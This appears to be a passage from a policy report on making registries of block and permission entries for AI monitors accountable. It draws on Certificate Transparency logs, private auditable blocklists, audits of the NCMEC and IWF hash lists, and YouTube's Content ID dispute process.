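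Outsiders could find eMudhra's keys because certificate authorities publish their intermediate certificates. A secret registry would lose this check, which worked best here, because outsiders could not scan its entries.

Once the operator has confirmed a compromise, block entries need a different response from certificates. Suppose a hotline has added 200,000 correct hashes over ten years, and an intruder then uses its account to add 500 false ones. If enforcers drop everything from the hotline, they lose 400 correct entries for each false one they remove. Now suppose the operator's record shows that the break-in happened after 1 March, and that the hotline has added 3,500 correct hashes since then. If enforcers suspend only the entries made after that date, they suspend seven correct entries for each false one. These numbers are invented, but a reliable date would usually save many correct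 entries.

It can be difficult to tell when a compromise began. DigiNotar's intruder was inside for about a month before the company noticed, so the operator should choose a cutoff date well before the first sign of trouble. It can leave an entry active if another contributor has independently checked the same picture. Enforcers could treat the remaining hashes as unverified, holding matching images for human review and suspending automatic bans and reports.

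With permission entries, enforcers can more safely suspend everything the contributor approved and ask people to verify again. A hospital's security team could still lose access to an AI tool in the middle of an attack, so the operator could reverify teams handling live incidents first.

An intruder could also use a contributor's account to delete valid entries. On the web, revoking a certificate makes a site stop working, so its owner soon finds out. When somebody deletes a block entry, the monitor stops matching the file, and the people sharing it won't complain. A registry should therefore delay large deletions and have a second person confirm them, even if it lets contributors add entries immediately.

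## Transparency logs: recording every entry where others can check it

A registry operator that records every submission can trace what an intruder added through a contributor's account. But outsiders have to trust that record, because the operator could edit it to hide an embarrassing entry. They once had to trust certificate authorities' records in the same way. Engineers built Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that browsers now rely on, in response to the DigiNotar break-in.

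### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose a bakery orders a new certificate for `bakery.example`:

1. The authority checks that the bakery controls the domain. It then prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate but which browsers won't accept, and sends it to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. The signature also covers the certificate's contents, so nobody can reuse the timestamp for a different certificate. By signing, the log's operator commits to adding the certificate within a set period, typically up to 24 hours.
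3. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bakery.
4. When somebody visits the bakery's site, the browser checks the timestamps as well as the authority's signature. The major browsers require timestamps from two different log operators, as Treitz (2026) reports in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*.
5. Log watchers download the new entries and search them for names they care about. If the bakery finds a certificate it didn't order, it can ask the authority to cancel it and warn the browser makers.

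Transparency logs make a false certificate hard to use in secret, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one, and they accept false certificates as well as genuine ones. An attacker may also have up to a day when a false certificate works in browsers but watchers can't yet see it.

The logging requirement comes from browser makers. It isn't in the CA/Browser Forum's baseline rules, as Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*. For years an authority could leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer didn't need browsers to accept it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closed most of this gap. Since 15 June 2026, any authority that Chrome trusts has had to log each website precertificate before issuing the certificate. Two weeks earlier, DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging, according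 to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*.

### Eight certificates and one hash

Logs use a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, to let people check that a log contains a certificate, and that its operator hasn't changed old entries, without downloading billions of records. Changing a single character of a certificate changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different certificates with the same hash.

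Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log's software hashes each one, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. If H(a, b) means the hash of a followed by b, the whole tree is:

```
h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)     h56 = H(h5, h6)     h78 = H(h7, h8)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)                     h5678 = H(h56, h78)
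root = H(h1234, h5678)
```

The root depends on all eight certificates. If the log's operator altered certificate 3, h3 would change, and so would h34, h1234 and the root. The operator regularly signs the current root and the number of certificates under it, so the operator can't later deny having published that version.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 3, the log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking computes h3 from the certificate itself and then works up the tree:

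1. H(h3, h4) gives h34.
2. H(h12, h34) gives h1234.
3. H(h1234, h5678) gives the root.

If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Doubling the size of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Eight certificates need three hashes because 8 is 2³, and a billion need about 30 because a billion is just under 2³⁰. At 32 bytes per hash, a 30-hash proof is 960 bytes long.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a watcher saved the signed root when the log held six certificates, and the log now holds eight. The old root was H(h1234, h56). The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the watcher does two calculations:

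```
H(h1234, h56)           should equal the old root
H(h1234, H(h56, h78))   should equal the new root
```

If both are right, the log's operator has only added certificates after the first six. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 in the meantime, the old and new roots would require different values of h1234. The operator can still rewrite the log, but anyone who kept the old signed root can prove that it did.

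### One log, two histories

A consistency proof compares a tree with an earlier version that the same person saw, so it can't show whether other people saw the same tree. In a split-view attack, a dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one with a false certificate for a bank and one without it, and show the bank's watcher only the second. Each tree grows properly and passes every check.

A simpler attack would be to have the log operator sign a timestamp for a certificate but never add the certificate to the log. Browsers would accept the certificate because they check the timestamp and don't ask for an inclusion proof, since asking would tell the log's operator which sites each person visits.

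The two-log rule helps because, if either operator is honest, the false certificate appears in that operator's log. But browsers recognise only seven or eight log operators, and the attacker can choose any two of them. As Treitz points out, the system therefore relies on all but one of the recognised operators being honest.

Google has a partial remedy. Chrome users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. Treitz's formula for the chance of catching an attack is the same as the weakest-link formula. If Chrome reports 1% of the certificates these users receive, an attack that reaches them 100 times has about a 63% chance of detection, while one that reaches them five times has about a 5% chance. These figures are invented, but the check is clearly better at catching mass surveillance, as in Iran in 2011,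 than an attack on one journalist. Users also have to trust Google to do the checking and give it part of their browsing history.

Another remedy is witnesses, independent parties that check a log's growth and countersign its roots. A witness keeps the last root it signed. When the log has a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes how witnesses work together to give everyone the same view of a log. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, software can require a quorum, a minimum number of witness signatures, before it trusts an inclusion proof.

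A quorum should be more than half of the witnesses. If there are *n* witnesses and the quorum is *q*, two conflicting histories need 2*q* signatures between them, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, a split view needs at least one dishonest witness if the quorum is three, and at least three if the quorum is four. If the quorum is two, it needs none, because the log's operator can show one history to two witnesses and the other history to two more.

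Software that requires evidence from several logs also has to count the logs correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a tool for checking signatures on software. Users could require evidence from several logs, but the tool counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed this. A registry with a threshold rule would have the same flaw if it counted endorsements without checking that they came from different contributors.

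### Symantec and Fina

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a precertificate for `google.com` that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec said it came from internal testing and reported 23 such test certificates. Google then searched the logs and found more, and Symantec's next review turned up over 2,600, most of them for domains that nobody had registered. Treitz cites the case as a success for the logs. Google used them to discover the problem without Symantec's help and then to check Symantec's account of its mistakes. Such a check had been impossible with DigiNotar, whose records were damaged. Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

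The logs worked much less well for Cloudflare. Its service at the address 1.1.1.1 looks up domain names for millions of devices, so anyone impersonating it might see which sites people visit or send them to the wrong ones. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 and put all of them in public logs.

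Fina cancelled five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour, but others stayed valid for weeks, and three were still valid when someone raised the matter on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. By then the first certificate was more than 18 months old. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its bug bounty programme, possibly from the same person, and staff misjudged both. Cloudflare began its investigation on 3 September, after a message on a public mailing list.

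Few companies were better placed to notice. Cloudflare runs logs of its own, as well as a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons why this didn't help:

- The service did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- Cloudflare has so many names and certificates that its staff could not keep up with manual reviews, and it had not built good enough filters.
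- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

Fina said that someone had entered the wrong IP addresses in test certificates, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify that, but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service. The danger was also limited because Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

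Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most software that looks up names through 1.1.1.1 doesn't require timestamps, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs without making them less useful to an attacker. An AI registry would have the same weakness if some enforcers accepted unlogged entries.

### How much log watchers miss

Most domain owners can't read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day in 2018. Owners therefore rely on services that search the logs for them. Li and colleagues tested five of these services by asking each for the valid certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and combining the answers into a reference list.

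The best service, Censys, missed 12.6% of the certificates on the reference list, and the worst, run by Google, missed 52.3%. The services mostly did much better on 5,000 less popular sites, missing between 0.1% and 22.2%, depending on the service and how popular the sites were. The true gaps could be larger, because a certificate that all five services missed would not be on the reference list.

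SSLMate, whose service missed 47.1% on the first test, disputes this. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, replied to the study in a mailing-list thread started by Kimura (2023), *Reliability of Monitors*, objecting that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results and had counted certificates that browsers would have rejected anyway. He also said they could not name a single properly logged certificate that SSLMate had really missed. Ayer sells the service, but his objections are specific and anyone with the correspondence could check them, so the 47.1% deserves little weight. The objections don't explain the other services' gaps. Censys told the researchers that a data migration might have caused some of its missing results.

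Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with six services over 52 days in early 2020, collecting 964,050 certificates for about 4,000 domains (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Certificate Transparency Revisited*). Depending on the service, between 8.4% and 65.7% were wrongly missing from the results at some point.

Many of these certificates were only late. The service with the 8.4% figure, crt.sh, eventually returned all of them, but Entrust's service never returned about 54%, mostly because it stopped after 5,000 results per search. A short delay does less harm than a permanent gap but still gives an attacker time to use a false certificate.

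An attacker could also have exploited some of the faults. Browsers ignore capitalization in domain names, but Entrust's search didn't, so it missed all 1,428 certificates whose names mixed capital and small letters. A false certificate for `WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm` would have worked in a browser without appearing in a search for `www.facebook.com`.

These measurements are more than six years old, and the services have changed since, so the percentages are weak evidence of how complete each service is today. Reliability is still sometimes a problem. In June 2026 a participant in the mailing-list thread *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (2026) apologised for poor service at crt.sh, the tool that Cloudflare had used to investigate Fina.

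Li and colleagues suggest a simple test of these services, in which authorities regularly issue certificates for test domains and somebody checks whether each service reports them. A registry could do the same with harmless test entries to learn whether its log watchers were still working before a false entry arrived.

Someone must also fix the problems that a log reveals. In *Private Key Leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) used the logs to match leaked private keys with their certificates. They sent thousands of emails but had great difficulty reaching the certificates' owners. Of the affected certificates that were still valid, 20% had been exposed for more than two years. A registry could avoid some of this by requiring every contributor to keep a working contact address in the log.

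### What a logged entry proves

A logged certificate proves that somebody with the authority's private key signed it before the log's operator published it, but not that the authority had good reason to sign. The logs contained both Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 and the ones Cloudflare had ordered from DigiCert. All of them were properly signed by an authority, and only Cloudflare knew which ones it had ordered.

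The signature also shows only which key was used, and anyone could have used eMudhra's eight weak keys. The log must store the signature too. Treitz found that if logs stored only a certificate's contents, a dishonest log operator could blame an authority for a certificate it never issued. People who compare the signed roots they have received can prove that a log's operator showed them different histories, but without the hidden certificate and its signature, they can't tell which authority, if any, was at fault.

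Each contributor to an AI registry should therefore sign its own entries. The log could then prove that Acme's key registered a pattern on 3 March, so Acme couldn't blame the operator. It wouldn't prove that Acme had any right to the pattern.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

An authority currently logs a certificate as an extra step while issuing it. Merkle Tree Certificates would combine the two steps. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft for the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

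An authority would put its new certificates in a tree and sign the root once to cover them all, as Digital Watch's *Chrome unveils 3-phase quantum-resistant HTTPS upgrade with Merkle Tree Certificates* explains. Each website would give browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. In the eight-certificate example, the site with certificate 3 would present h4, h12 and h5678. A proof for a tree of a million certificates would need about 20 hashes. A certificate outside the tree would have no valid proof, so an authority could no longer issue a working certificate before logging it.

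The main reason for the change is the size of the new signatures. A future quantum computer could forge the signatures that certificates use now, and the replacements are much larger. Today's certificates carry a signature from the authority and one from each log, so replacing all of these signatures would add a lot of data to every new connection. Sharing one signed root among many certificates avoids much of this. The split-view problem remains because a dishonest authority could sign two conflicting trees, so outside parties would still need to compare the trees or countersign them.

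The system was not yet in general use at the start of December 2026. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, confirms that Chrome will support these certificates and that most other major browsers have announced support too. Google is working with authorities to make them available very early in 2027, and testing has begun on whether different organisations' software works together. Chrome and Cloudflare had started experimenting earlier, and IETF (2026) listed their first results on a working group's agenda in March. The design has no record yet of exposing a false certificate.

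### What a registry's log should record

An AI registry could adopt the same basic rule, with monitors acting only on entries that come with proof of logging. This fails safely for permission entries, because an applicant whose entry lacks proof can't get in and will probably complain. People notice such mistakes quickly in browsers. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* reports that 16 authorities mishandled a change of logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected.

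For block entries, the same mistake would let harmful material through unnoticed. An enforcer could therefore act on an urgent block entry as soon as the entry has a signed timestamp, and raise an alarm if it is not in the log a day later. The enforcer could wait to act on a permission entry until it had been in the log for a day. A hospital would then have time to object before a stranger got permission to attack its systems.

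The log should record what happened to each entry as well as its creation. Suppose Acme registers the overbroad pattern `*.secrets.yaml`. The log might contain these records:

| Record | Date | Contributor | Category | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 3 March | Acme | Code pattern | New entry, action: notify |
| 5870 | 2 April | Acme | Code pattern | Entry 4101 changed from notify to block |
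| 6022 | 9 April | Acme | Code pattern | Entry 4101 withdrawn, matched unrelated code |

Records can't be deleted from the log, so Acme has to withdraw the entry by adding a new record, and monitors follow the latest one. Anyone can work out that the block applied for seven days, and a developer whose session stopped on 5 April can show that the pattern was later withdrawn as a mistake. If the log kept only current entries, this evidence would disappear on 9 April.

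The log, not the contributor, should set the time of each entry. Recording the contributor and category lets watchers notice odd behaviour. For example, a hotline that normally adds 50 hashes a day might add 5,000 on a Sunday night, or a child protection group might register a code pattern. The log should also record the action, because a change from notify to block can do far more harm than the original entry. Where the registry has a threshold rule, the log should list everyone who endorsed the entry and record whether each of them examined the material.

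The log should record why each entry was withdrawn, because an expired entry is different from a mistaken one. Anyone could then calculate each contributor's known error rate. If Acme withdrew 40 of its 400 patterns as mistakes, its rate would be 10%. But a contributor that ignored every complaint would have a known error rate of zero, so the log should also record complaints and their outcomes.

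Finding people to watch the log is harder. A bank has a reason to look for certificates with its name on them, and a hospital would likewise want to look for permissions to test its systems. The maintainers of an open-source library might look for patterns taken from their code, if the log showed the patterns. But a developer can't watch for an entry that will block a project they haven't started, and nobody can tell from a hash that it belongs to their holiday photo. The operator would probably have to pay an auditor to check those entries, and the auditor would need to see entries that the public log can't show in full.

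## Auditing entries that must stay secret

Every certificate in the logs is public, but many registry entries can't be. A public list of Acme's patterns would help thieves and might give away trade secrets. Anyone could use a public list of abuse hashes to check which pictures would escape detection. Researchers have also shown that some perceptual hashes can be used to approximate the original picture, so publishing the hashes could expose the victims.

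Publishing only a hash of each entry doesn't let outsiders audit entries while keeping them secret. Acme's pattern `acme_internal_` is short and predictable, so a thief could hash a few million likely names and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, as in a timestamped commitment, prevents this. But outsiders can then see only that Acme added something on 3 March, not whether Acme was entitled to add it.

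### A signed entry in an encrypted list

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a way to make a secret list partly checkable. The design is for apps with end-to-end encryption, where the company that carries a message can't read it, so the check has to happen on the user's phone. The company compiles the list, and the app blocks a listed file or warns the user.

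Suppose a hotline wants to add a picture:

1. The hotline hashes the picture, signs the hash with its private key, and gives the hash and signature to the company. The company doesn't need the picture.
2. The company decides whether to enforce the entry. For example, it might require signatures from several contributors.
3. The company blinds the hash, which means combining it with a secret number so that nobody else can recognise it. It derives an encryption key from the result and uses that key to encrypt the hotline's signature.
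4. The company sends every phone the full table of blinded hashes and encrypted signatures. It also adds a hash of the whole table to a Merkle tree, as in a certificate log, and each phone checks that its own table is the latest one in the tree.
5. When the user sends or receives a file, the phone hashes it and gets the company to blind the hash without seeing it. If the result is in the table, the phone derives the key, decrypts the signature and checks that the hotline really signed this hash. If the signature is invalid, the app treats the file as harmless.

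In the last step, the company must apply its secret number to a hash it never sees. As a toy example, suppose the file's hash is 4, the company's secret number is 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

- The phone picks a random number, 3, and computes 4³ = 64. The remainder is 18, which it sends to the company.
- The company computes 18⁵. The remainder is 3, which it sends back.
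- The phone cancels its own random number by computing 3⁴ = 81. The remainder is 12. (The power 4 cancels the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and in this example the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so a 12th power is the same as a first power.)

The phone now has 12, which is the blinded hash, since 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. The company saw only 18, which a different hash and a different random number could also have produced. With the very large numbers used in practice, the phone can't work out the company's secret number either.

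Someone could still run millions of files through the app to learn which ones are on the list, so the company has to limit how many queries each phone can make. Thomas and colleagues leave open how to do this.

The phone detects only exact copies, so changing one pixel is enough to avoid detection. Thomas and colleagues accept this limitation because attackers can make innocent-looking files that match a listed perceptual hash.

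### What a user or an auditor can prove

The design is meant to give users and auditors three kinds of evidence:

- **Proof of origin** identifies every contributor behind a match. The user can show it to anyone, and the contributor can't plausibly deny having signed.
- **Proof of consistency** shows that everyone who checks the same file in the same period gets the same verdict. The company can't quietly block a document in one country or for one person.
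- **Proof of auditability** fixes the complete list in force at a given time, so the company can't show an auditor a cleaner list afterwards.

Whether an auditor can use this evidence depends on what they are allowed to see. An unprivileged auditor, who could be a judge, a journalist or any member of the public, sees only public data and whatever a user hands over. If a user brings a blocked campaign poster, the auditor can see that it is a poster and confirm that a particular hotline signed its hash.

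An unprivileged auditor can also catch a company that switches lists. For example, a company might add a protest photo to its list, send that list to certain phones, and replace it an hour later. Both versions leave a timestamped record in the tree, so the auditor can see that the company updated its list more often than its policy allows, even without knowing what changed.

A privileged auditor, who can see the hashes and the original files, can rebuild the table, confirm that it matches the public record, and look at every picture. Few people could lawfully do this job for child abuse material, and fewer would want to, so it is understandable that Thomas and colleagues don't recommend anyone for it.

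Proof of origin is awkward for users because they have to admit to having a file in order to complain about it. That is easy with a campaign poster but much harder with an intimate picture. Thomas and colleagues suggest complaining anonymously or through a journalist or court that hides the user's name. They also warn that proof of a match could help someone punish the user, for instance if the authorities force a person to unlock their phone.

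None of these proofs stops a contributor from signing a false entry. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest treating contributors as "covert" adversaries, who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. This seems to fit an established charity or a company that sells to other companies. It fits an intruder with a stolen signing key much less well, because the evidence will point to the key's owner. It also doesn't fit a government that orders an entry openly.

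### Costs, and eight earlier designs

The calculations are fast enough that the user would mostly be waiting for the network. On a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone released a few years ago, preparing a query took about 100 microseconds and processing the answer took 69. The server took about 76 microseconds, and each message was 32 bytes.

Storage is a bigger problem. An entry with one signature takes 98 bytes, and each further signature adds 64. The IWF's 3.2 million hashes would need about 316 MB on every phone, or about 522 MB if two contributors signed each one. A second version of the design keeps the list on the server and lets the phone fetch a small part of it without revealing which part. But the server then needed 1.4 seconds of computation per query for a list of about 870,000 entries and 4.6 seconds for about 3.5 million, which is far too slow for a busy messaging service.

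Thomas and colleagues compared their design with eight earlier ones, including Apple's 2021 plan. None of the eight provided proof of origin, consistency or auditability, because each relied on the company running the list to follow the rules. It isn't surprising that Thomas and colleagues' design did best, since they chose the criteria. But the gap matters because a user whose file was blocked under the earlier designs could not have proved who was responsible, even though most of those designs protected the user's files at least partly from the company.

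### Proving that something is not on the list

A signature helps only after a match, whereas Apple's critics wanted some assurance beforehand that the list contained no political material. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of public check for systems like Apple's:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the set of hashes, and the public can verify the certification.
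- The company can prove that a particular lawful picture is not in the set, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The second check could help a human rights group that worried about a famous protest photo, but it only covers pictures that somebody thinks to check. A group could get proofs for 1,000 well-known photos and learn nothing about a leaked document that only a few people have seen. The third check matters in a system like Apple's, where the company learns about matches and the user doesn't. Without it, a person might never find out that a stranger had looked at their holiday photos.

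Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. They also say that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the hashes or the software that uses them. With the first check, for example, the public still has to decide whether the groups that approved the list reviewed it carefully.

Some later work has made private lists more capable without making contributors more accountable. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) presents a system that checks files for exact and near matches against a secret list of malware. The sender of a file does the slow, private check once. The recipient then does a much faster check that the file passed and that the pass hasn't since been withdrawn, for example because the file was found to be malicious a day after it was sent.

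Zhang and colleagues also made the private hashing of files much more efficient. For an average email attachment of 194 kB, the most direct method would take 231 times as long as theirs and send 43,505 times as much data. But their comparison with the alternatives covers efficiency, dishonest users and out-of-date checks, not who made an entry. A company could adopt their system and still be unable to tell a blocked user whom to complain to.

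### When the AI provider can already read the content

Much of the Google design exists to hide the user's files from the company. An AI provider normally receives prompts and uploads in readable form because the model has to process them. Hiding them from the provider's own monitor would therefore achieve little. The provider can keep the list on its servers and look up each file there. The 316 MB would be a nuisance on a phone but is trivial in a data centre.

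Query privacy still matters if someone other than the provider runs the registry. In the Husn design, the provider sends code or fingerprints to an outside service, which could learn a lot about customers who have done nothing wrong. A blinded lookup could prevent this for exact matches. The provider could instead download the list and run the checks itself, but then Acme would have to trust every participating provider with its secret patterns.

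A developer whose session stops still needs to know whether the block came from Acme, from another contributor or from the provider's own rules. The provider could supply a receipt with Acme's signature, the entry's record number and proof that the entry is in the log. This would prevent the provider from blaming Acme for a block that the provider itself chose to impose.

The receipt works better for pictures than for code. Somebody with a listed picture can compute its hash and confirm that the contributor signed that exact hash. A pattern such as `acme_internal_*` matches thousands of names, so a developer can't derive it from their own file. They can prove that Acme registered something, but they need a privileged auditor to confirm that it matches their code. Planted honeypots are easier to check because their text is fixed, so a developer who has the string can hash it.

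Receipts also help a thief find out which files set off an alarm, so for stolen code or abuse images, the provider might have to delay the receipt or give it only to an auditor.

Consistency becomes harder to check because users can't see the provider's servers. If the registry's operator sends one provider a different list, the providers can detect it by comparing the signed roots of their logs. But a provider could download the correct list and then apply some entries only to customers in one country, which the log would not show. To detect that, an auditor would have to submit the same harmless test files from different accounts and places and compare the results. This test would still miss a rule that applied only to one named person, unless that person agreed to help.

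### What reviewers found on NCMEC's list

The proofs can show an auditor the right list, but someone still has to look at the material itself. NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content moderation contractor, to do this for its list of child abuse material. Concentrix (2024) describes it as the first audit of any such list. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023, nine moderators reviewed all 538,922 items, including 325,885 videos. Each item got two separate reviews against the US federal definition of child pornography.

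The moderators found 59 exceptions, which is about one item in 9,000:

- 50 did not meet the definition.
- 5 were cartoons or anime that showed sexual exploitation of a child but fell outside the definition.
- 2 were damaged videos that would not play.
- 2 showed sexual content, but the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days. The error rate is very low and is the best evidence available that a large secret list can be accurate, but it also shows that even a careful organisation makes mistakes. If a company had automatically banned accounts over those 50 items, some people could have lost their accounts over misclassified material.

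The moderators' speed is one reason to think the true error rate was somewhat higher. They did nearly 1.08 million reviews and spent 40–65% of their working week on them. If all nine moderators worked eight hours every weekday, they had roughly four to six seconds per review, including the videos. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* calls it a three-month audit, which would allow about six to ten seconds. Many of these pictures are sadly easy to classify, and the moderators may have viewed several at once, but a few seconds is not long to judge whether someone is 17 or 18.

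The moderators also knew what answer to expect, because they were asked to agree or disagree with NCMEC's assessment. An auditor could measure how much this influenced them by secretly mixing in lawful pictures that aren't on the list. If the moderators objected to only half of these pictures, the 50 listed items they rejected would suggest that about 100 were wrongly listed. NCMEC also chose the auditor and trained the moderators to use its systems, although Concentrix reports that NCMEC gave no direction once the audit began.

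The result applies only to NCMEC's own list. Companies can also use other hashes, including the IWF's. *Understanding CSAM detection*, by the industry group Tech Coalition, explains that company databases can include material that platforms identified themselves. Nobody could audit Take It Down in the same way, because NCMEC never receives the pictures.

Auditing every item is expensive, but NCMEC would have learned little from a small random sample. If 59 of 538,922 items are wrong, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and it would have had about a 0.2% chance of including a single planted political picture. An auditor with a small budget should probably spend most of it on new contributors and unusual bursts of entries, and sample the rest at random to estimate the overall error rate.

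### What inspectors found at the IWF

The IWF's outside inspections look mostly at how its staff work. *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022) describes a two-day visit that November by a retired High Court judge, a security consultant, a clinical psychologist and a police specialist in the UK's abuse image database. Among other tasks, they checked whether decisions on hashed images were consistent, and they were satisfied with the overall consistency. The public report gives neither the number of images they checked nor an error rate, so it can't be compared with the NCMEC audit.

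It does report that the IWF's quality assurance staff look at nearly every decision and intervene in 8–10% of them, mostly over technical errors. This suggests that fewer than one decision in 20 had a substantive error when it reached them. The figure counts mistakes that colleagues caught, so it is weak evidence of how many remain on the list.

The IWF has kept up these checks as the list has grown. It reports that it assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, and that about 198,000 of those reviews were for quality assurance or to add detail, not to add new hashes. Outsiders would learn more from the number of those reviews that led to a correction than from the total, if the IWF published it.

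### Where experts disagree

Trained people often disagree about this material, even without pressure or bad faith. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) studied five organisations that maintain hash databases. Two required three reviewers to agree on every entry. One had gone from three reviewers to two after finding that the third added little, another varied the number with the difficulty of the picture, and the last had no fixed procedure.

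Rottier and colleagues then ran an experiment with Dutch police experts whose job is to classify such material. The experts classified each of 2,031 images and videos as child abuse material, animal pornography or something else. They agreed on 89.4% of the files when they couldn't see each other's votes, and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes.

Some of that rise could reflect better judgement, since a colleague's vote can draw attention to a detail. But Rottier and colleagues warn that reviewers may have followed the earlier votes. The two conditions also used different files, so one set may have been easier. A registry that lets its reviewers see earlier votes shouldn't treat three matching votes as three independent opinions. Even when reviewers could see earlier votes, at least one of the three experts disagreed on about 8% of the files.

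These figures are consistent with the NCMEC audit because the police sample was deliberately varied and included borderline material, while NCMEC's list contained only items that had already passed its review.

The police reviewers later discussed why they had disagreed. They found age hard to judge, especially in poor-quality pictures, and they sometimes interpreted a pose differently. The most common reason was that one of them had recognised a picture as part of a known series. Under Dutch law, a picture that looks harmless on its own can count as abuse material if another picture in the same series shows explicit abuse. An auditor who saw only the harmless-looking picture might reasonably call the entry a mistake.

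### What no proof can settle

If a child protection group signed the hash of a political cartoon, all three proofs in the Google design would succeed even though the entry was false. Thomas and colleagues treat whether an object is actually harmful as outside their protocol's scope.

Whether an entry is correct often depends on whose definition applies. Concentrix used US federal law, the Dutch police used Dutch law, and one of the databases that Rottier and colleagues studied accepts only material showing severe abuse of real children under 13. A picture of a 16-year-old could therefore be a correct entry on one list and a mistake on another. Similarly, an auditor can run Acme's code pattern against millions of public files and count the matches, but somebody has to decide how many matches make a pattern too common to belong to Acme.

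A contributor should therefore sign the definition it used along with the hash, and add a note when the reason isn't visible in the picture itself, such as when the picture is part of a series. The auditor can then check the entry against a stated rule, and an AI provider can choose how to act on it. The provider might ban accounts automatically only for entries that meet the narrowest definition, and have a person review the rest.

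## Correcting a false entry: notice, appeal and expiry

Auditors will miss some false entries, and the first person to encounter one may be the user it blocks. To get it corrected, that user must learn that a registry caused the refusal, find out who made the entry, and persuade someone to withdraw it. Then every enforcer has to stop acting on it. When Acme's pattern stopped the developer's session, it helped that the message named Acme. If the assistant had displayed only a general refusal, the developer would probably have blamed the model and rephrased the question.

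### Content ID

YouTube has enforced a registry of patterns since 2007. Its Content ID system compares every upload with reference files, which are recordings and videos that copyright owners supply. When part of an upload matches, YouTube automatically applies the action the owner chose, which can be to block the video, take its advertising revenue, or track its viewing figures.

Only approved owners can add reference files to YouTube's Content ID. *Qualify for Content ID* requires applicants to show that they need the tool, give evidence of material they hold exclusive rights to, and sign an agreement. *Content eligible for Content ID* bars public-domain recordings, sound effects and anything the owner has licensed non-exclusively, because other people may lawfully use the same material. A similar rule would keep `*.secrets.yaml` out of a code registry, since other people may use the same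 filename pattern.

In 2025, 7,626 copyright owners had access to YouTube's Content ID and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Their files produced 2,502,941,368 claims.

YouTube limits access to Content ID because one bad file can affect thousands of videos. Its copyright transparency report describes a news channel that submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

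### How an uploader disputes a claim

Suppose Content ID claims a musician's video:

1. YouTube notifies the musician. Its rules require owners to supply enough detail for an uploader to see what they are claiming and who owns it. For a sound recording, that means the title, artist and record label.
2. The musician disputes the claim. The claimant, not YouTube, has 30 days to release it or reinstate it. If the claimant doesn't answer, YouTube releases it.
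3. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the musician can appeal. The claimant then has 7 days to give up or file a formal request to remove the video.
4. If YouTube removes the video, the musician can send a counter notification, a legal request to restore it. If YouTube accepts this, the claimant has 10 business days to show that it has gone to court. Otherwise the video goes back up.

The claimant's deadlines add up to about seven weeks, although some uploaders can skip the first dispute if the claim blocks their video. A developer in the week before a product launch couldn't wait that long. But the deadlines favour the uploader when a claimant doesn't respond, whereas Husn's "require approval" action leaves the user waiting.

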